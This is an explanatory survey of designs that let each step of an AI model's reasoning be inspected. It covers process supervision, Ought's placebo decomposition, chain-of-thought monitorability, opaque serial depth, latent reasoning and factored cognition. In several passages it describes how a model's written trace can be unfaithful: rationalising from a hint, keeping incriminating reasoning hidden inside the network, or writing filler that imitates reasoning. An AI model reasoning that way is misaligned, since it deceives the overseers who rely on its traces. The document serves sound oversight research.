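# Designs that make each step of AI reasoning inspectable before the next step is taken

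## What it means to inspect reasoning one step at a time

Stepwise inspection means building an AI system to reason in separate steps, so that a person, a program or another model can examine each step before the system takes the next. More commonly, the system finishes first and a second model reviews the output. Both arrangements can catch mistakes, but they differ in how much they reveal about the facts and inferences that led the system to its answer. For a medical reviewer or a policy adviser, these can matter as much as the answer itself, because a right answer that came from a lucky guess gives no reason to trust the next one.

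### Tokens, forward passes and traces

Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 forward passes.

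Each pass through a model has a fixed depth, which limits how much the model can work out before it produces a token. Writing down intermediate results eases this limit because later passes can read them. The text a model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers adopted chain of thought because it made models better at hard problems, and its use for oversight was an added benefit.

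Someone reading a trace sees the tokens but not the computation inside each forward pass, where a lot can happen. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers followed the activity inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it completed a rhyming couplet. A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends in that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

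A step is the unit of reasoning that the inspector checks, and the designer chooses its size. It can be a line of working, a sub-question, a line of code or a logical inference. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split reasoning traces at each blank line. This produced dozens to over a hundred steps per answer for models in their ordinary mode, and hundreds to a thousand or more for a model set to "think" at length. No person will read a thousand steps for every answer, so the choice of unit also largely determines who or what can check the reasoning.

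### Checking the result, the steps or the finished text

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on every step, including the last, which states the answer. Most later work uses this distinction. Either kind of feedback can train the model or select among candidate solutions. The feedback can come from people or from a trained model that scores steps, called a process reward model.

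After-the-fact verification is a different kind of thing. A second model, which had no part in producing an output, judges it once it is finished. The second model may receive the trace along with the answer, but the reasoning is over by then, and its verdict does nothing to the way the first model reasons. (If a developer feeds those verdicts on final answers back into training, they become outcome supervision.)

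The choice between outcome and process can matter even when the answers are equally good. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on grade-school word problems in two ways. A version that learned only from whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of test problems wrong, and a version that imitated worked solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. Annotators then checked 200 correctly answered problems for each version and found a bad step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the other's. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed, but the outcome-trained model did worse whether an error had to be seen by both raters (7.9% against 4.8%) or by only one (31.7% against 18.0%).

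### The placebo question

Scoring each step does not necessarily show what an answer is based on. This is easy to see with the question "Did this paper use a placebo?", which Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on in *Iterated Decomposition*. They were at Ought, the research organisation that developed Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific literature. A placebo is a dummy treatment that looks like the real one, so that participants cannot tell which group they are in. Reviewers ask about it because it affects how much they can trust a trial's results. One of Ought's examples was a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania.

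The simplest way to get an answer from a model is to ask for it in one go. Ought tried this with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time with room for 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply together. The prompt included as much of a paper as would fit, asked whether the study was placebo-controlled, and told the model to think step by step. A follow-up asked for "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". The model got 69% of 48 test cases right. It wrote out some reasoning, but nobody could tell which part of the paper its answer came from.

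Suppose a second model now checks the answer "Yes" for the azithromycin paper. It finds a sentence explaining that the placebo was the liquid of the azithromycin suspension without the drug, in identically labelled bottles, and correctly approves the answer. This check establishes that the paper supports "Yes", but not how the first model reached that answer. The first model may have relied on the same sentence, or it may have answered "Yes" because most trials described in this vocabulary have a placebo.

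In a version with three inspected steps, the same question goes like this:

1. **Find passages.** The program shows the model two paragraphs at a time and asks which is more relevant, until it has a short list. A paragraph on how the researchers assigned communities to azithromycin or placebo beats one on the history of trachoma control. The inspector reads the list and looks for anything missing or off the point.
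2. **Judge each passage.** The model sees one paragraph and has to decide whether, going by that paragraph, the paper used a placebo. The inspector compares one paragraph with one verdict.
3. **Conclude.** A fixed rule combines the verdicts: "No" if any paragraph gave "No", otherwise "Yes" if any gave "Yes", otherwise "No". Anyone who reads the rule can see that a single mistaken "No" would override any number of correct "Yes" verdicts.

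Ought's actual program was longer. One branch judged the paragraphs, and another used the ranking as it worked through the trial arms (the groups researchers divide participants into). Ought's developers read the steps after a run, with the correct answer at hand, to fix the program. They did not go further and pause the run at each step until a checker approved it.

The full program classified 98% of the test cases correctly, compared with 71% for the method Elicit used at the time, which picked one paragraph and answered from it. Separating the steps also made it possible to see where the older method failed. All 14 trials it got wrong did have a placebo, and each error began when the finding step missed the relevant passage.

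The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for splitting up the question than they look. A keyword rule that searches for "open-label" and then for "placebo" scored 94%, about two cases behind the program. The program did better on the harder task of describing the placebo, scoring 65% on 20 cases against 10% for the keyword rule. Today's models can take in a whole paper at once and would score differently, but an answer given in a single step would still have no visible source.

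### Valid steps and faithful traces

An inspector can check whether reasoning steps are valid and whether they are faithful, two questions that people often confuse. A step is valid if it follows from what came before it, which anyone who can follow the argument can check. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. A well-argued trace is poor evidence of faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on what happened while the model was running.

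An explanation can be valid without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and a user asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The steps it describes are valid, but Anthropic found a different process inside the model. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to find its own way of doing them.

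However, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and this explanation is not a trace in the strict sense because it came after the answer. The researchers also found the problem within traces. Given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and picked intermediate steps that would lead to it. But on an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, they also found the trace's intermediate step inside the model.

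The azithromycin run is the opposite case, a faithful record of a bad inference. In the branch based on trial arms, the model correctly identified one arm as a likely placebo. The program then asked it whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model answered "Yes", although, according to the description in its prompt, the placebo came in an identical bottle. A fixed rule returns "Unclear" if participants can tell, so the branch returned "Unclear". The wrong "Yes" produced that result, so a developer reading the record could find the fault and know what correcting it would do.

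The program's final answer was still right, because the other branch had returned "Yes" and the last rule let a "Yes" override an "Unclear". A step is load-bearing if removing or changing it would alter the answer. The mistaken "Yes" was load-bearing for its own branch but not for the final answer. To judge how much an error matters, an inspector also has to check whether it affects the final answer.

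Could a careful enough reader infer faithfulness from validity? Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give an example small enough to settle the matter. They trained small networks on chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where the arithmetic is modulo 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Call the opening problem *e*₁ and the middle expression *e*₂. A network that reasons stepwise computes its answer from *e*₂ alone. A network that skips the step computes it from *e*₁ alone, and *e*₂ is decoration. Both can print exactly the same correct chain. They come apart only if someone interferes: replace the 18 with 30, and the stepwise network answers 11 while the other still answers 96. Wang and colleagues use the word "faithful" for both properties, a weaker sense for chains that are merely correct and a stronger one for chains on which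 the answer depends. Only interference of this kind, or a look inside the network, can establish the stronger one.

### Legible, complete and causally responsible

Ought made the general case for inspecting reasoning in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), a year before the placebo study. Ought said its argument contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato of the word-problem study.

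One argument for inspecting reasoning is that for some tasks, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, results arrive too late to learn from, so people can judge only how the system reached its answer. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Another argument is that a system trained on a measure of results learns to do well on that measure, and no measure fully separates what is good from what only seems good.

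The approach works only if a long task can be broken into short ones that each make sense on their own. Ought warned that a system can look this way in a diagram without being so in practice. MuZero, a game-playing program, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but because training adjusts all the components together to win games, that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. Any stepwise design faces the same risk. Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end will almost always improve its performance on any single metric, and that more structured systems had already lost out in computer vision and language processing. A reader of Ought's post doubted that the people maintaining a process-based system would resist end-to-end training for long.

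In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed a related programme under the name "externalized reasoning oversight". The idea was to make a language model think out loud and to use what it writes as a channel for oversight. Researchers would have to find tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, build models that pass the tests, and then watch the reasoning for anything they disapprove of. Lanham admitted that "authentic" was still a vague term. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, replying to the proposal, spelled it out as three requirements:

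- **Legible.** A reader can understand each step well enough to judge it.
- **Complete.** Everything the conclusion depended on is in the record.
- **Causally responsible.** The conclusion came out as it did because of the recorded steps.

The requirements are independent. A printout of every number a network computes would be complete and causally responsible, but nobody could read it. A trace that gives two real reasons for an answer and omits a third, such as a hint in the user's question, is legible but incomplete.

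The gap between a step being legible and being causally responsible for the answer is the hardest to see. Du and colleagues illustrate it with a model's reasoning trace on a geometry problem. In one step, the model writes that it may have misread the setup and will check. In a later step, it writes that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps read much alike. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The earlier step made no difference to that frequency, while the later one, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

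Reasoning can meet all three requirements and still be bad. The wrong "Yes" about the azithromycin participants was readable and recorded, and it caused the "Unclear". A step checker, which judges whether each step is valid, is meant to catch this kind of error.

For the placebo question, the requirements separate the two versions fairly sharply. The answer given in one go has a legible trace, but nothing shows whether the trace is complete or whether the answer depended on it. Having a second model check the answer afterwards adds evidence that the answer is true, but leaves both questions about the trace open.

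When reasoning is split into separate steps, the design itself gives some assurance that the recorded steps produced the answer. Reppert and colleagues reason that if a later step receives only the output of earlier ones, and has no other information from which it could solve the task directly, then that output must have helped cause the answer. The concluding rule in the placebo program receives only the verdicts on the paragraphs, so the record of how the program gets from verdicts to conclusion is complete, and the recorded verdicts caused the conclusion.

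The judging step offers less to inspect. The model reads a paragraph and returns "Yes", but its answer may draw on something outside the paragraph, such as information about the published trial from its training data. Factored cognition, which divides a question into parts that do not share the wider context, limits what each step can draw on, but every step a language model carries out still involves some computation that nobody reads.

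## Keeping the model's written reasoning as the record

The simplest inspectable design keeps the reasoning that a model already writes and treats it as the record. The record's value depends on how much the model can reason without writing it down, which the network's structure limits.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In a forward pass, each layer updates an internal state, a long list of numbers, for the current token, and the top layer's state gives the probabilities for the next token. Through a mechanism called attention, a layer can also use the states that the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack or forward along the text. It gets from a high layer back to a low one only when software picks a token and feeds it into the bottom layer on the next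 pass.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, bases much of its case for reading traces on a limit to how many steps in a row a model can compute before it writes a token. If every operation in a calculation needs the result of the one before, a model with 60 layers can carry the calculation through only those 60 layers in one pass. To continue, it has to put an intermediate result into a token and start again from the first layer. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 1,000 passes in a row.

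So on a hard enough problem, the trace must contain information that the model uses. That information might still be unreadable, because a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical claim that models by default use words in a trace much as people do, because they learn from human writing. They call the two claims together the "externalized reasoning property".

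A layer is an imprecise unit, because designers can put more or less computation into one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead. This is the number of simple operations on the longest path through a calculation when everything that can run in parallel does. Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions but has a depth of 4, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the pair sums, and so on. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a token of the trace.

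For a transformer with *L* layers, internal states of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds on this depth for the company's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Text length has little effect. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, so doubling the text adds 20.

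Complexity theory gives some reason to think that such a limit matters. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. A model that has to plan at length should therefore need its trace. But nobody can say which plans a model could work out within a depth of 11,662.

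### What can stay out of the trace

A model can do a lot of computation within one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used two pathways to add 36 and 59, and nothing it wrote revealed them.

Later passes can also use hidden work from earlier ones, because the software stores the internal states from earlier tokens. A model can therefore use spare capacity at an easy token to prepare for something several tokens ahead. Training encourages this because it adjusts each pass to help with all the tokens that follow, not just the next one. A hint in the user's question can reach the answer the same way without being mentioned in the trace, so the trace is only one of many paths from question to answer. The stored states don't get around the depth limit, since a state from layer 40 can feed only layer 41 and above.

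The depth argument therefore shows that some of the reasoning is in the trace, but not necessarily the part an inspector cares about. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, an inspector depends on the model writing it out anyway, which models don't do reliably. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to find when a model had settled on its answer. Models often kept writing after that point, though how often varied with the difficulty of the task. The extra text contributed little to the decision, and stopping the models early saved up to 68% of tokens with minimal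 loss of accuracy.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that researchers overstate the case against traces by testing models on questions that don't require one. He cited work from Google DeepMind and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggesting that traces become more faithful as tasks get harder. This fits the depth argument, but it is less reassuring for someone inspecting a model's reasoning on a question like the placebo one, which a current model can answer without writing anything down.

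### Making each pass shallower

If extra layers let a model do reasoning that it doesn't write down, one remedy is to use a smaller model, which has fewer layers and must write out more of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that smaller models that reasoned for longer could match a larger model while being easier to monitor, though this took more compute.

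*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a post from a research mentorship programme, gives two reasons why small models won't be enough. Bringing a small model up to a large one's ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, takes far more computing than training the large one. Some work, such as recalling facts, also takes much less computing inside a forward pass than in written reasoning. The team proposes keeping the large network and letting it stop partway through its layers whenever the next token is easy to predict.

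To do this, they add a small component called an exit head after every fifth layer. It reads the current state and gives a probability of stopping there, and software uses that probability to decide at random whether to stop. If the model stops, the remaining layers leave the state unchanged, and the top of the network turns it into a next-token prediction. The states that the skipped layers store for later tokens also come from this frozen state, so later tokens can't use hidden computation that those layers would otherwise have done.

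Training has two stages. The first teaches the model when stopping is safe, using the original full-depth model as the teacher. At each layer *k*, the team converts the teacher's state into a next-token prediction and measures how far it is from the final prediction. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*ₖ, which is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. They turn it into a stopping score:

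*s*ₖ = 2(1 − σ(*c* · *D*ₖ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from one half at zero towards 1, and *c* is a setting called the KL factor. The score is 1 when layer *k* already agrees with the final layer, and it falls towards 0 as they diverge. The probability of exiting at layer *k* is *s*ₖ multiplied by the probability of not having exited earlier. The new model learns to match both the teacher's predictions and these exit choices. A low KL factor makes the model more likely to exit early.

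The team tried five settings on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 50 grade-school maths problems. GPT-5 graded the coherence of the output out of ten.

| KL factor | Tokens that exit early | Layers saved, on average | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
| 1.0 (standard) | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
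| 2.0 | 43% | 5.3% | 8.4 |
| 4.0 | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0.0% | 8.9 |

At the standard setting, nearly half of the tokens exit early, but mostly between layers 20 and 25 of 28, so the average saving is less than two layers. Coherence drops from 8.9 to 7.5. The only setting that removed a substantial share of the computation also wrecked the output.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to push exits lower. The reward is

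*R* = *R*(task) − λ · (average exit layer) − β · *D*(KL)

where the last term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Raising λ puts more pressure on the model to stop early, so a developer could set it high where oversight matters most.

In March 2026, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues reported first results from this stage in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on questions about what characters in a story believe. Average layer use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, higher than the original model's. Training also rewarded correct answers, though, so the early exits may not have caused the gain. The model mostly learned to skip its last layers on all tokens, and it stopped even earlier on a few very predictable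 ones, such as the "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

The team has not shown that any of this makes traces more faithful or easier to monitor, and Pavlova and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work. A model under pressure to exit early might write filler that resembles reasoning to gain more passes, while the real decision happens in the lowest layers. The original post raises this possibility and describes a plan to test for it by replacing tokens in the trace. Hard tokens can also still use every layer, so the maximum depth available for hidden work is unchanged.

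### Answering from the trace alone

A different approach leaves the depth unchanged and removes every path from question to answer except the written trace. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads a question and writes a trace of limited length. The same model must then produce the answer from the text of the trace alone, without the question. Because it reads the trace afresh, it also can't use the internal states it built up while reading the question. A process is "Markovian" if its next state depends only on its current one.

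Viteri and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning. They reward a trace for making the correct answer more probable, measured against the probability the untrained model assigns to that answer after reading its own trace. They also penalize wording that strays from what the untrained model would write, which discourages private codes.

Before training, when Llama 3.1 8B had to add fifteen numbers, it listed them and then gave a wrong total. After training, it kept a running sum, writing "6 + 89 = 95", then "95 + 38 = 133", and so on, so anyone can check each step.

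The comparison model had the same training but could still see the question when it answered:

| Test | Before training | Answers from the trace alone | Also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
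| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

The restriction lowers scores by only about 3.6 percentage points on average, but by 13 points on general knowledge questions. Other models, even the small and much older GPT-2, also assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers when given the trained model's traces. This suggests that the traces are in ordinary language and not in a code that only the trained model can use. On four of the five tests, corrupting the trace also reduced performance more in the trained model than in the comparison model.

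The design guarantees that everything the answer needed from the question passed through the written trace, but not that the trace shows how the model reached its conclusion. Suppose a model trained this way reads the azithromycin paper and immediately settles on "Yes" because trials described like this usually have a placebo. It then writes three sensible sentences about identically labelled bottles. In the second stage, it answers "Yes" based on those sentences, which don't mention its original reason.

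Viteri and colleagues say this is possible in principle and do not claim full faithfulness, but they think the penalty on unusual wording and the limit on the trace's length make it unlikely in practice. The depth argument gives further assurance on hard problems. If the model can't solve a problem while reading the question, it has no finished answer to work backwards from and has to use the trace to find one. As with any trace, the assurance is weakest on easy questions.

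### Recurrent depth

Everything so far assumes that the depth of a pass is fixed and fairly small. Some newer designs change this. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This saves memory because the model reuses layers instead of storing more of them. Looping need not make a model deeper, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once, but a developer can raise the number of loops far more easily than the number of layers.

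Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that companies report the depth of their models. For a standard transformer, their measure comes to roughly

depth ≈ *L* · (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the size of the internal state and *S* the length of the text. A 60-layer model with a state of 8,192 numbers, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 5,160. Running all its layers twice per token doubles that. No openly available model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown so slowly that a doubling would amount to years of ordinary progress. A variant in which layers at different depths share their stored states would go much further. It would let information travel from high layers back to low ones without passing through a token, so depth would grow with the length of the text.

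The issue became public in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used the technique in part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra, because they expected competitors to copy the technique and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about being able to monitor traces, and that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

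If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, that could still be a large increase over its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, think those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed.

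Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, disagrees in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese news site that published a translation, he thinks stronger models write shorter traces because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that in OpenAI's previous generation of models, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. The public evidence is inconclusive. Even if he is right, a shorter trace gives an inspector fewer steps to check.

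### Steps made of vectors

Latent reasoning replaces the written steps with vectors. In Coconut, a design from Meta, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding its last layer's output, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer. Because no readable token comes between the steps, 1,000 of them have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

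A model has to learn to reason in vectors. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces one written step at a time with a vector until none are left. CODI, a related design, trains a model that reasons in text alongside one that reasons in vectors, and makes their internal states more similar at a key token. Reasoning in vectors is attractive because it is more efficient. In one replication on maths problems, a CODI model got 56.0% right using about 13 tokens and vectors per problem, while the same base model reasoning in text got 59.4% with about 30 tokens.

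A design can be hard to classify. Some models reason in newly invented symbols, which are as discrete as words but never had a human meaning. Others take in a blend of several possible words at once. Sheffield and colleagues count both as opaque. They also exclude designs in which a developer translates a model's internal states into blocks of text and back again at every step, because the result would look like a written trace but the words would only encode numbers. Under their rule, a step counts as readable only if it consists of words that the model learned from human material and still uses as that kind of data. But the rule covers only how developers built the model, so a trace that turns to gibberish during ordinary training still passes.

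This judgement makes a large difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) puts the model's opaque depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what passes between rounds. If they can't, that figure is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds, usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

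In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent vectors per answer. They first checked whether the vectors affected the answer by cutting the latent reasoning short and forcing the model to respond. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors, while models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps. Earlier work had credited Coconut's success on such puzzles to a parallel search in the vectors. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave every version the same training data, the advantage over answering immediately almost disappeared.

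On maths problems the vectors did matter, so the rest of the study focused on maths. For each vector, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled, then searched the lists for the steps of a known correct solution. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution adds 30 and 40 to get 70, and those numbers appeared in the vectors in that order.

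Among correctly answered problems, the search found a complete solution in 93% of cases for Coconut on GPT-2 Small and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. Solutions taken at random from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the high rates were not simply due to false matches. For the other three models, though, the search had to take some numbers from the question, and without them the rate fell to between 8% and 17%. Those models' vectors mostly held intermediate results, and a reader would have to work out which numbers had produced them.

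When the models answered wrongly, a correct solution was present in only 24% to 36% of cases. To find out what the model did instead, Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that needs no known solution. It proposes an equation that would produce the number in a vector, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the vector changes as the equation predicts. With three such checks per step, the method recovered a full trace for 93% of correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 Small if one check had to succeed, and 67% if all three did. It recovered traces for wrong answers far less often, by as much as 62 percentage points. A failure to decode the reasoning is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show the inspector which step was faulty.

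Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational because a model may not have used a solution that can be decoded from its vectors. The models also reasoned in six vectors, did simple arithmetic and were trained on written solutions, all of which make their reasoning easier to recognise. The same methods may fail on a model that learns to reason in vectors from the start, with no written steps to imitate.

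## Splitting a question into separately answered parts

A model that reasons in one continuous run, whether in words or vectors, has the whole question available throughout, so any detail can influence any part of the answer. Factored cognition splits the question into parts and has the model answer each one in isolation, without most of the information in the full question.

### The procedure

1. A developer writes the sub-questions in advance, as Ought did for the placebo program, or the model writes them as it goes.
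2. Software starts a fresh run of the model for each sub-question. The prompt contains only that sub-question and the inputs it needs.
3. The software records every prompt and every reply.
4. A fixed rule, or another run of the model, combines the replies into an answer.

Suppose someone asks whether the azithromycin trial used a placebo and adds, "I doubt it." A model that answers in one go reads this remark first, and could lean towards "No" because of it without mentioning it in the trace. In the factored version, the run that judges a paragraph receives only that paragraph and the question of whether it indicates that the trial used a placebo, so the remark can't affect the verdict.

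Answering each part in isolation is meant to make the record complete because, apart from what the model learned in training, everything a step could have used is in its recorded prompt. The recorded steps also produce the answer, but only if the step that combines the sub-answers doesn't receive the original question. If it does, the model could ignore the sub-answers and answer the question directly.

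Some developers of AI agents now isolate steps to improve reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a planning method that gives each sub-goal its own confined context. When sub-tasks share a history, a mistake on one can spread to unrelated decisions.

### Hiding the question from the inference step

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), an early design from DeepMind, splits each step of a logic problem into two runs of a language model. The selection run receives the question and a list of facts, and picks the facts needed for the next step. The inference run receives only those facts, without the question, and writes down what follows from them. Software adds the new statement to the list and repeats the cycle a set number of times. The last inference is the answer.

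In one problem, the task is to work out what colour Greg is. The listed facts include that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. In the first round, the model selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are white. In the second, it combines this rule with the fact that Greg is a lion and infers that Greg is white. A reader of the record can see that the conclusion depends on a single other lion.

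When the model could write freely in the selection run, it often made up facts. The researchers therefore had it score each fact on the list and took the highest-scoring one.

On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with this method, 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. Comparison with the direct-answer score overstates the method's advantage, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected text exactly. When the model could choose from a list of options, which is easier, it got 57.31% right without writing any reasoning.

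Later that year, Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained a separate model for each job. The selection model could output only labels such as "sent 3", which software replaced with the matching sentence, so it could not invent a fact. After each inference, a model called the halter judged whether the system had enough information to answer. On science questions, the halter then received the last inference and the answer options, but not the question, and picked the closest match. If the system never had enough information, it returned "Unknown".

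Creswell and Shanahan tested whether answers depended on the recorded reasoning by swapping in facts from a different problem. The split system's accuracy on the science questions fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. A model trained to write its proof and answer in one run fell only from 64.6% to 30.0%, so nearly half its score didn't depend on having the right facts. Some of that 30% probably came from guessing, since this model always had to pick an option and the split system did not. But it also cited invented facts in 60% of problems when the list of facts included irrelevant material, while the split system never did.

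On logic problems that needed five steps, splitting lowered accuracy to 38.4%, compared with 44.6% for a model that wrote the whole proof in one run and used the same kind of halter. The split system did better, by 63.4% to 56.8%, only when both could explore several lines of reasoning and keep the ones that another model scored highest.

### Testing faithfulness on ordinary questions

Unlike logic problems, most questions don't come with all the facts needed to answer them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested factored cognition on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. The model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrote its own sub-questions. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it would write a sub-question about when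 each band formed, get 1996 and 2004 from separate runs, and conclude "Yes".

The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a halfway version, in which the model wrote the sub-questions and answered them all in one run. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake into a step, or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one run | Sub-questions in separate runs |
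|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The halfway version helps to separate the effect of isolation from that of the question-and-answer format. The format alone accounts for most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes. But it left the model more easily swayed by the user's suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did, and only separate runs reduced the suggestion's influence.

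Answering sub-questions separately didn't remove the influence of the user's suggestion, because the run that writes the sub-questions and the run that combines the answers both receive the original question, including the suggestion. The combining run can also often answer correctly without the sub-answers, since the model got 72.8% of the questions right with no reasoning or worked examples. This may be one reason about two-thirds of answers stayed the same after a mistake in a step, though the answers may not have depended on some of those steps.

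The evidence on bias also mainly concerns one kind of bias. When the researchers instead gave the model worked examples whose correct answer was always "A", none of the three methods lost much accuracy, and the test didn't distinguish between them.

### Repairing a program from its record

Ought used the record of separate steps to find and fix the ones that failed, in a workflow it called iterated decomposition. A developer starts with the simplest possible split, runs it on questions with known answers, finds the step that failed, then divides that step further or rewrites its prompt. To support this, Ought built a debugger called the Interactive Composition Explorer, which shows a tree of every call in a program, with each call's inputs and outputs.

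In the placebo program, the branch that worked through the trial arms returned "Unclear" whenever it found an arm that looked like a placebo, not only for the azithromycin paper. This was visible in the record but not in the 98% accuracy score. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the branch that judged paragraphs one at a time.

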